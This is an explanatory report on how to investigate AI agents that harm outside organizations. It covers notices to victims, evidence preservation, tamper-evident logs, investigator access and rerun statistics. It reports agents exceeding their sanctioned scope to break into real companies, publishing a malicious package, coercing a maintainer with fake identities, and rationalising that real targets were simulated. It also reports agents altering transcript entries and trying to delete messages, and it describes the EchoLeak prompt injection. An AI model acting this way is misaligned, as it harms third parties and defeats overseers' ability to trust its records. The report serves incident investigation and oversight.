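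The investigators also saw little of Hugging Face's side of the incident. Both main sets of data came from OpenAI, and METR relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face. Its report is therefore weak evidence of how much damage Hugging Face suffered. The report also doesn't settle the companies' disagreement over when the agents took over the Modal customer's sandbox, because the time it gives, "in the morning of July 9th", fits both accounts. The investigators did not examine whether agents had used the message board to attack other organizations, except where such an attack was a step toward attacking Hugging Face.

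### Was it a good precedent?

Much of the reaction concerned what the investigators could not do. Fortune (2026) reported that critics asked why the investigators had only six days on site, and why OpenAI had limited them to the Hugging Face attack when its agents had also broken into OpenAI's own network. Others asked why OpenAI had not stopped the tests once it knew about the message board.

Even so, some readers learned more from the outside report than from OpenAI's. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what people already knew and reflected little on its decisions and safety culture. He found the outside report far more alarming, because the agents' behaviour matched long-standing predictions about AI in more ways than he had expected.

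METR thanked OpenAI for the transcripts and for arranging conversations with staff, and said that this set "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". It also thought it very valuable to bring in independent researchers early, while a company is still investigating. METR had a reason to be generous, because it knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and it acknowledged that this had influenced some of its drafting choices.

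The record supports the investigators' view on early access. Within four weeks of signing the agreement, they had read part of a very large body of evidence, corrected a common belief about why the agents attacked, and published the results. Their doubts about the data also led OpenAI to measure how much was missing and collect a fuller set.

The critics have the better case on scope. With more time, the investigators could have read the results they had to leave aside, but they still could not have learned why OpenAI's staff missed the warnings or whether the company's remedies would work. To answer those questions, they needed terms that gave them access to the earlier records and to the people who made the decisions.

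The arrangement also depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill, which limits its value as a precedent. OpenAI set the dates, had the final say over non-public information, and decided after each visit whether there would be another. Most of the published analysis came from the third visit, which OpenAI had not promised when the work began.

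## What if the harmed organization does not know it was harmed?

Hugging Face knew it had an intruder before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic discovered the intrusions first, in its own transcripts, and then had to tell the affected organizations. When the victim has noticed nothing, an investigation may depend on the operator deciding to look.

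### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It searched 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and by July 24 it had found three incidents. In each, a model doing a capture-the-flag exercise, where the task is to find data hidden on a simulated network, got into a real organization's systems instead. Anthropic notified its evaluation contractor and the three organizations on July 27, and went public on July 30.

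The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. In its closing summary, Anthropic says the same of all three, although elsewhere in the post it says it was still trying to reach the third. The earliest activity dated from April, so about three months passed before Anthropic tried to contact at least one victim. Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software package to the PyPI registry more recently. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14* of the newsletter readwrite, uses PyPI's public records to date it to July 18. PyPI's security systems removed the package the same day, but a security company's scanner had already installed it and leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

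Anthropic had the evidence from the start. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The July search also missed the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organization's systems. Anthropic found it in August, at least six months later. On September 9, Anthropic said it had notified all affected parties, but it did not say whether this organization had already noticed the intrusion.

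Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts. A Claude model reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's internal work contained no fifth case like the first four. It is weaker evidence about cases that look different, and it doesn't rule out smaller ones that would still matter to the affected organization. The categories Anthropic lists, including its red team's work and its training environments, are also internal, so a customer's agent could have caused harm without leaving a trace in any of them.

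A search for unknown incidents should go through the transcripts twice, once with the reasoning and once with only the actions and their results. Mythos 5's reasoning swayed the monitor, but the same monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it.

Other developers probably also need to check whether their agents have harmed outside organizations. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, spread across all the major AI companies. Most of these cases may have harmed nobody outside the company involved, but the company can't know that until it checks.

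### The evaluation contractor

All four incidents happened in test environments built by the same contractor, which Anthropic named in July as Irregular. The models were told that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew it was open.

Both companies contributed to what followed. Irregular chose a name for a fictional target that turned out to match a real company's website. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which set no limits on where the model could look. Either company could have tested the connection beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible for making repairs but doesn't establish who failed to do what.

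A harmed organization that wants to know what happened may need records from both Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's transcripts contain the model's actions, while the test environment's configuration and network logs could show which connection was open and since when. Irregular helped with Anthropic's review and also began its own investigation, though its work was part of what was being investigated. If a contractor builds tests for several developers, someone also has to check the other developers' runs for the same mistake.

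In August, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices. Partners should cut test environments off from the internet by default, confirm that each task is solvable, state what is out of bounds, and have a monitor that alerts a person and ends the run when a model exceeds its limits. These practices would have made the incidents much less likely. The published list doesn't cover what happens after an incident, such as who tells a harmed third party or how long a partner must keep its logs.

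### What changed between July and September

On August 31, about a month after its first explanation, Anthropic added two failures of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) to the operational failures it had already identified. This revision left open how far the models had understood that their targets were real, and the September 9 assessment went further.

| | July 30 | September 9 |
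|---|---|---|
| Known incidents | Three | Four |
| Type of failure | Closer to an operational failure than to one of alignment | A configuration error that exposed serious misalignment |
| Why the models attacked real targets | They believed, "arguably reasonably", that the targets were simulated | They tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and were reckless in pursuing the task |
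| The research model that stopped | A possible sign that more advanced models respond better | Possibly a lucky outcome |
| What Claude Opus 4.7 did to one company | Took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

The company concerned would care most about the last difference. An organization that believes someone has read its database will change its passwords, but if someone has deleted records it must also find out which ones and restore them. Anthropic may have told the company about the deletions privately in July, but its public account did not mention them.

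In September, Anthropic also admitted to a training decision that nobody outside the company could have discovered from logs. It had produced two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries. Staff found the other version more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released that one. The company now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

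Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise also didn't support the hopeful view that models improve steadily from one to the next. The older Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 22% of runs, a lower rate than either of the two newest models, though Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates.

Most of the July errors made the incidents look less serious than they were. At least one later error made them look more serious. In September, Anthropic wrote that the research model had entered several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to one the next day. Anthropic attributes its early overconfidence to its wish to disclose quickly, and the record is consistent with that. It published within a week of finding the incidents, revised its own diagnosis before any outsider had reported, and released the full 1,022-page transcript of the worst case. But a developer also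 has a commercial reason to blame a test's configuration rather than its model's behaviour, and readers of the July post could not tell how much that had influenced the explanation.

Waiting for a better explanation would have been worse, because the victims would have gone another six weeks without knowing they were harmed. Other organizations should treat a company's first account as a notice of what happened. They can use its dates and lists of affected systems immediately, because they can check them against their own records. They should wait for more evidence before relying on its explanation of why the model acted or its assurance that there are no further cases.

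### How AISI handled the same question

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was more cautious in its first account of a similar incident. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

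Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI said it had found no resulting real-world harm, but couldn't yet be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

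AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the agents' behaviour on October 23. For AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

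This supports Anthropic's September diagnosis over its July one, and it comes from a body that didn't train the model. AISI has a stake because it designed the test that went wrong, but it had already acknowledged faults in the design, including prompts that made some tasks look unsolvable. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two studies differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognized they were being evaluated. A single investigator might have settled on one explanation, leaving readers unaware that the evidence allowed another.

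### Anthropic's agreement with METR

METR is also investigating all four of Anthropic's incidents, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic said it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators. In July, Anthropic had also planned to let METR run the models involved, which METR could not do at OpenAI, but Anthropic's September summary of the signed agreement doesn't mention this access.

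The results do not appear to be out. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November, but later that month METR's list of updates still had no report on the incidents. The list is incomplete, though, since it lacks the August report on OpenAI. For now, the revised diagnosis of the four incidents comes only from Anthropic.

An investigator with good access may still be unable to publish a detailed report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A harmed organization would need more detail than that, and it should not have to wait for an outside investigator's report to get it.

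### What the notice should contain

A notice has to let the recipient find the incident in its own records. It should first give a time window, with the time zone, from the earliest moment the agent could have reached the recipient's systems to the agent's last known action. The times that operators report can be wrong. Anthropic said the malicious package was live for roughly an hour, then 90 minutes, then less than an hour. PyPI's records, which Hakan consulted, show that the registry quarantined it within 18 minutes.

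The recipient also needs a list of the systems and accounts the agent touched, and of what it read, copied, changed or deleted there. The list should include any credentials the agent obtained, even if it never used them. Deciding whom to notify can be difficult. Fifteen systems, all apparently owned by security vendors, installed the package, but Anthropic counted only one company from that incident among the three it notified on July 27. The owners of the other systems had also run hostile code and would have had reason to check those systems.

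Identifying traces, such as network addresses, account names and file names, let the recipient verify the operator's claim. Anthropic gave PyPI such traces but did not publish the package's name. An outsider known as Boyd identified the package anyway, apparently by early August, and Hakan confirmed the match from public download figures and the registry's log of changes. He points out that this works only for someone who already has an idea of what to look for. A victim that has noticed nothing does not, so the traces belong in the private notice even when the operator withholds them from the public.

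The notice should name a person who can answer questions. It should also give the recipient a way to confirm that the message is genuine, because an unexpected email about an AI model breaking into a company's database looks a lot like fraud. If the operator can't reach the victim, a platform that both use may be able to. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and the two worked together to notify the users the agents had contacted.

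Finally, the operator should state what it doesn't know and when it will write again. It should send the notice as soon as it has a usable set of facts, ahead of any statutory deadline and before going public. In the invented case of the insurer whose agent overwrote a parts supplier's prices, the first notice might contain the following:

- The agent was active on the supplier's ordering system from 22:40 to 01:15 UTC on the night of March 3. It had been running with the same permissions since February 27.
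- It logged in to one account and overwrote the price list. The insurer has found no sign that it opened customer records, but four minutes of the transcript are missing.
- The connection came from one network address, which the notice gives, along with the account name and the first price that the agent changed.
- The insurer's head of security is handling the case, and the supplier can reach her through the switchboard number on the insurer's website.
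- The insurer doesn't yet know why the agent entered the system or whether earlier runs did the same. It has asked the cloud provider for its logs and will write again by March 9.

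## How should evidence be preserved?

In the invented case, the insurer admitted in its first notice that four minutes of the transcript were missing and that it had only just asked the cloud provider for logs. Whether anyone can fill those gaps depends on what each company saved in the first hours. Each company has to keep its records from being lost, be able to show later that nobody has changed them, and find out what its systems never recorded.

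### What to freeze, and how quickly it disappears

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of running machines | Operator, harmed organization, cloud provider | A restart or reset, at once |
| Test or deployment environment | Operator or its contractor | Automatic clean-up when a run ends, or a rebuild |
| Staff messages | All parties | Auto-delete settings, sometimes within days |
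| Transcripts with reasoning | Operator or developer | Scheduled deletion, often after 30 days |
| Tool and network logs, monitoring alerts | All parties | Routine overwriting, after days or months |
| System prompts, settings and tool versions | Operator | The next update, unless someone keeps the old versions |
| Exact weights | Developer | Deletion of older versions to save space |
| Training records | Developer | Clear-outs of old data, over months or years |

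An AI provider may have no logs to preserve. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the company deletes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, and never logs them for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. If the insurer's agent ran on an OpenAI model under such an agreement, the insurer would have the only full transcript.

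Stored transcripts can have gaps too. METR estimated that container resets had erased records of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. Other transcripts stopped too early. One agent apparently posted a message two hours after its transcript ended.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator gives a model, takes up almost no space but is easy to lose. Ezell and colleagues describe how a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025 led it to bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations. An investigator who had only the corrected prompt would not find that cause. Developers also have to keep a record of each change made in training, because the final weights alone don't show which changes went into them. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company suspected that several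 changes had done harm in combination, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

The harmed organization should save the damaged systems as the agent left them, the last backup from before the incident, and its access logs. In the invented case, the supplier needs to copy the overwritten price list before restoring the old prices.

### The steps

Both companies should start as soon as outside harm looks possible, before anyone knows the cause.

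1. Issue a legal hold, which is a written order to stop deleting anything relevant. It should list the systems, accounts, people and dates it covers, and the staff who manage automatic deletion should confirm that they have switched it off. It should also cover on-call chats and alerts that staff dismissed, because these show what people knew and when. Cloud providers, contractors and the other company need a written request to do the same.
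2. Copy whatever vanishes fastest, starting with the memory of affected machines. If possible, disconnect a machine from the network without turning it off. Leaving a system running can also destroy evidence, as when a cockpit voice recorder overwrites itself.
3. Make a full copy of each disk, log and set of weights, and store it where nobody can edit it or delete it before a set date. Investigators then work on a second copy. For the model, save the exact version along with its settings and tools, because a provider can change the model behind a product name.
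4. Compute a cryptographic hash of every file. This is a short string that a program derives from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is a price list or a model's weights, and changing one digit in the price list gives a completely different string. If the hash still matches a year later, the file is almost certainly unchanged.
5. Compare each machine's clock with a reference clock and write down the difference. If the supplier's server runs four minutes fast, the investigator should note this and leave the log alone.
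6. Send the list of hashes to an outside party before anyone starts the analysis. Hashes reveal almost nothing about large files, so a developer can deposit the hash of its weights without handing over the weights. But nobody can rebuild a file from its hash, so the outside party should also hold encrypted copies of the most important logs.
7. Start a custody record, and add a line whenever someone copies, moves or opens a piece of evidence.

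The supplier's custody record might begin like this:

| Time (UTC) | Person | Action | Start of hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4, 08:50 | Supplier's IT manager | Copied the order database before restoring prices. Server clock four minutes fast | 7c1e |
| March 4, 09:30 | Supplier's IT manager | Sent the hash list to the supplier's outside lawyer | 7c1e |
| March 6, 14:05 | Outside investigator | Received the copy and recomputed the hash, which matched | 7c1e |
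| March 6, 14:20 | Outside investigator | Made a working copy and returned the original to locked storage | 7c1e |

Missing timestamps can create a lot of work, as they did in the OpenAI investigation. The transcripts that METR received gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time. When METR tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The test drew disproportionately on stretches of transcript with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger.

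### Logs that reveal tampering

Hashing a record after an incident protects it only against later changes. Researchers are therefore developing logs that protect each entry as the agent works. Most use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches the hash in the next one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a draft internet standard for agent logs that uses a hash chain, with optional digital signatures.

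An operator that controls the whole log could still rewrite it and compute a new chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that such a log "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model". Both papers propose storing hashes on a blockchain, a shared record that the operator can't quietly change. For most incidents, it should be enough for the operator to send the latest hash every hour to its insurer or a timestamping service, provided that the operator can't alter the recipient's copy.

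Neither method can reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a fictional firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

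Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and false entries into agents' records. A hash-chained log kept by the agents' own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. The experiment was small, but the result follows from how the logs work. If an agent can break a rule without changing any independent record, the surviving evidence looks the same whether or not it did. Zhao proves that no reliable test can then certify that the agent followed the rule.

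The proof assumes that the second record is accurate and beyond the agent's control. Artifactory would not have met that condition, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to it. The harmed organization's logs are often a suitable second record, at least until the agent takes control of the systems that keep them. Investigators should compare the transcript with these logs, looking for actions in the transcript that are missing from the logs and for log entries that no transcript explains.

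### Is anything missing?

METR used the agents' message board to check whether the transcripts were complete, since a message missing from every transcript would reveal a gap. It drew 100 messages at random from the week of July 7 to 13 and had an AI agent search about 1,300 transcripts for the action that wrote each message. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the last one.

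An earlier test had gone much worse. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR traced only three of these to their authors using the roughly 285 transcripts it then had. OpenAI later traced six with a more detailed search, so a failed match can also mean that the search was poor.

If a share *p* of all items is missing, the chance that 100 random items are all present is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. So if none of 100 random items is missing, investigators can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the whole set is missing. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of items sampled gives a good approximation of this limit. It takes about 300 items to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

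METR could not trace one message, which raises the limit to about 4.7%. That is consistent with its conclusion that the agents in its transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages, although the sample alone guarantees only slightly more than 95%. The transcripts are a less complete record of what those agents did. Seven messages had no matching action, so the same calculation puts the limit for missing actions at about 13%. METR believed it had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, partly because its separate estimate of the losses from resets supported that figure.

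Even 3% of the board's roughly 63,000 messages, not counting files, would be almost 1,900, and one of those could be the message that started the attack. Someone hiding evidence would also remove the worst items, and a small random sample is unlikely to include them. Investigators should therefore trace every key event in the harmed organization's logs as well as a random sample. METR's test also did not cover agents that communicated elsewhere, because it began with messages on the board.

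### Is what remains genuine?

METR's estimate that about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries is a minimum, since a search finds only alterations that leave a trace. Hashing the transcripts afterwards would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when they were hashed. To catch a false entry, investigators have to compare it with a record that the agent could not write to, such as a network log.

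Agents could have tampered with the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. By July 19, they had gained administrator access to the systems that stored it. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages, but saw none succeed, and thought it unlikely that they had changed the board in any important way. However, METR had no transcripts from after July 13, so it could not check the days when tampering would have been easiest.

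### Repair and security

Staff should usually copy the evidence and verify the copy before they repair anything. If the harm is continuing and there is no time to copy, they should stop the harm and write down what evidence they destroyed and why.

OpenAI's response shows why this order matters. According to its technical report, after the July 19 alert staff preserved the files that agents had left on Organization 1's service and removed them from public view. Those files included the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two investigations, so OpenAI might have lost the clue if staff had quickly deleted them. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, but its account of the initial response doesn't mention copying them first.

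The research models posed a different problem, because leaving their weights in use was a risk but deleting them would have destroyed evidence. OpenAI reported that they were locked down by July 23, then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. It moved the models to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Re-encrypting a file with a new key changes the encrypted file's hash. A developer should therefore hash the unencrypted weights first and list every copy, or an outside investigator may be unable to confirm which model is in storage.

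An operator's evidence may include the harmed organization's secrets. OpenAI's agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have good reason to want every copy deleted, but the copies show what the agents took. A reasonable compromise is to keep one encrypted copy that neither company can open without the other's consent, and delete the rest.

### Privacy and the ChatGPT logs

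The best-known order to preserve AI records came from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

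OpenAI stored the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. The order did not affect its Enterprise and Edu products or its zero-retention customers.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025. An October 9 order confirmed this. Its title, as given by TechRound, includes the word "stipulation", which means the parties had agreed to it. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and logs from accounts the Times had flagged, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. On October 22, OpenAI said it was holding data from April to September. The April start fits its 30-day deletion schedule, since an order in May could save only what OpenAI had not yet deleted.

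The next dispute was over who could see the logs. The Times first asked for 120 million chats and OpenAI offered 20 million, The Decoder (2025) reported. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the transcripts were irrelevant to the case, but a later ruling gave it seven days to hand them over with identifying details removed.

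The case shows that a court can order a company to keep records months before the court decides who may read them. An operator that has harmed another company can do the same voluntarily, and can usually keep far less data by limiting the hold to particular agents, accounts and dates. European privacy law can permit this, because the right to have personal data erased does not apply where a company needs the data for a legal claim.

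### What the law says about lost or altered evidence

General rules against spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence, already apply to AI companies, and US bills would add record-keeping duties. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. After an intrusion into another company's systems, it can probably expect one from the day it learns of the harm.

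Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and the records cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures to make up for it, but no more than necessary. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the records before telling the jury to presume they were unfavourable to that party, or deciding the case against it.

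An operator that carelessly lets a 30-day deletion schedule run may therefore escape the worst penalties. Carelessness is harder to plead if the harmed organization has already asked the operator in writing to keep specific records. A cloud provider outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to preserve records unless it receives a subpoena or has agreed to preserve them by contract. But US authorities can require providers to keep existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the request for another 90, which is a good reason to report an intrusion early.

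Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must investigate any serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. After informing them, it doesn't need their permission to make such changes, and the article doesn't expressly require it to keep a copy of the original system. It is also unclear whether an emergency repair counts as part of an investigation. If a company using the system can't reach the provider within 24 hours, the provider's obligations pass to that company, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

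The rule has no practical effect yet. The Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 73's chapter among the exceptions. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define them. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, give the same dates for the duty to report incidents. Even then, a research model in an internal cybersecurity test, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, would probably not count as high-risk.

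The same amendment lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to keep data and documents, and lets it seal their records during an inspection. These powers mainly cover AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the AI Office can use them only to check compliance with the Act.

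## What access to logs, weights and staff do investigators need?

Preserved records are of little use if investigators can't read them, and which records they need depends on the question. In the invented case, the supplier's login record is enough to show when the insurer's agent overwrote the prices. To find out why, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and reasoning, and perhaps the model itself.

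### Which records can test which cause

In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues divided their three classes of cause further and listed the records that could test each one.

| Class of cause | What it includes | Records that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs |
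| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available to the agent | User prompts, the pages and files the agent read, each tool's version, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | Reasoning, actions, timestamps |

The transcript is the most useful single record because the reasoning, actions and timestamps in it can help with all three classes. The framework also calls for the exact model version, settings and random seeds, mainly so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

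One of the paper's examples is a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might fail to observe existing code and plan a duplicate, misunderstand subscriptions and leave out recurring billing, choose to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or carry out a sound plan without handling errors. In another, a customer-service agent gives generic advice whenever the ordering system limits its requests. Someone who read only the conversation might think the agent had ignored the customer's order history, but the tool's error log would show that the agent could not open it.

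The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could lead Copilot to reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the problem, but the public advisories left out what an investigator would need to explain it. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out which, Ezell and colleagues would want the logs and the model's reasoning. They would also want the change logs for Copilot's defences, to judge whether the fix was adequate.

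In the Hugging Face attack, the impossible tasks and the messages from other agents were contextual factors, and the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer was a cognitive error. METR could study both in the transcripts. The training that had made the main model so persistent was a system factor, and the evidence for it remained at OpenAI.

The framework is weaker on decisions that people make during an incident. Its three classes have no clear place for a choice such as letting the June 27 test run continue, although two of the four levels in the aviation scheme it draws on are organizational influences and unsafe supervision. Investigators have to interview the staff who made that choice and check their answers against the messages and alerts from the time.

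Staff can also explain the records. METR interviewed OpenAI staff partly to learn how the company had assembled its datasets, which a reader could not have worked out from the transcripts. Investigators should therefore speak to the engineers who assembled the data as well as those who ran the test or answered the alerts. They can speak freely only if their employer releases them from confidentiality, as Anthropic agreed to do for METR.

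### A ladder of access

Investigators' access can range from a written summary to the means to retrain the model, and each higher level lets them answer a further question.

| Access | Question it can answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | What does the operator believe happened? | Whether the records support it |
| Selected transcripts | How did particular agents reason and act? | How typical they were |
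| Full transcripts | How common was the behaviour, and who led it? | What the agents would have done in other circumstances |
| Ability to query the model | How does the model describe its situation at a given moment? | Whether that description is true |
| Ability to rerun the incident | Which circumstances changed the behaviour? | Where the tendency came from |
| Training data and training experiments | How did the tendency arise, and does a change in training reduce it? | Whether the remedy works in situations nobody tested |

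Transcripts chosen by outcome can mislead investigators. A search for signs of the intrusion, like OpenAI's first search, helps them reconstruct the attack. But it tends to leave out agents that did not take part, so investigators can't tell what set the attackers apart.

Even a full transcript gives only the model's own account of its motives. US Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up letter to Anthropic that raised this problem. Claude Mythos 5 had correctly reasoned that publishing its package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and had then convinced itself that they were not. The letter's writers had already asked Anthropic about evidence beyond transcripts to rule out this kind of self-persuasion.

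Investigators can get some of that evidence by querying the model. Anthropic's researchers cut the Mythos 5 transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human, and recorded the answers. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and to near zero when it published the package, after about 1,400 actions. An investigator who had queried the model only at the moment of publication would have concluded that it had never suspected any harm.

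The wording of the question also affected the answers. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described its reply as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When they asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Investigators should therefore ask several versions of a question at several points and publish all the results.

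Reruns allow a stronger test because investigators can change one circumstance and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's internal research model had looked for other targets after its assigned one shut down. When researchers added an instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty, it stopped in every rerun within four turns of finding that the target was gone. This suggests that the lack of an acceptable way to stop contributed to the incident, and that adding such an instruction could be an easy remedy. When reruns started from a later point, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns in only 40% of them.

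Investigators who have the weights can also examine a model's internal activity, which they usually can't do through ordinary paid access. For example, Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, an Anthropic tool for interpreting internal activity produced a description indicating that the surroundings were real. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

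Investigators need training records to find out where a model's tendency came from. OpenAI used AI to review millions of past runs from training and testing. In one training run that contributed to the main research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Investigators can use such records to see when serious cases became more common, but not to prove why, because many things change during training.

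A training experiment gives better evidence of cause. Anthropic found that adding more exercises meant to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. This result supports one remedy, but Anthropic never found the original cause. An outside investigator would need the developer's cooperation to run such an experiment, because it requires the training system and a lot of computing power as well as the weights.

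### How many reruns are enough?

A model can behave differently each time it runs, so one rerun proves very little. The arithmetic is the same as for missing messages. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of independent runs, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

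At a rate of 1%, the right-hand side is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or about 298.1, so investigators need 299 runs.

| Rate of the behaviour | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5.5% | 53 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In AISI's exercise, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, an investigator who ran the exercise five times would have about a 65% chance of seeing no unsanctioned action, and would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The rate combines several models, and nearly all the actions came from Mythos 5, so an investigator would need fewer runs for that model and more for the others.

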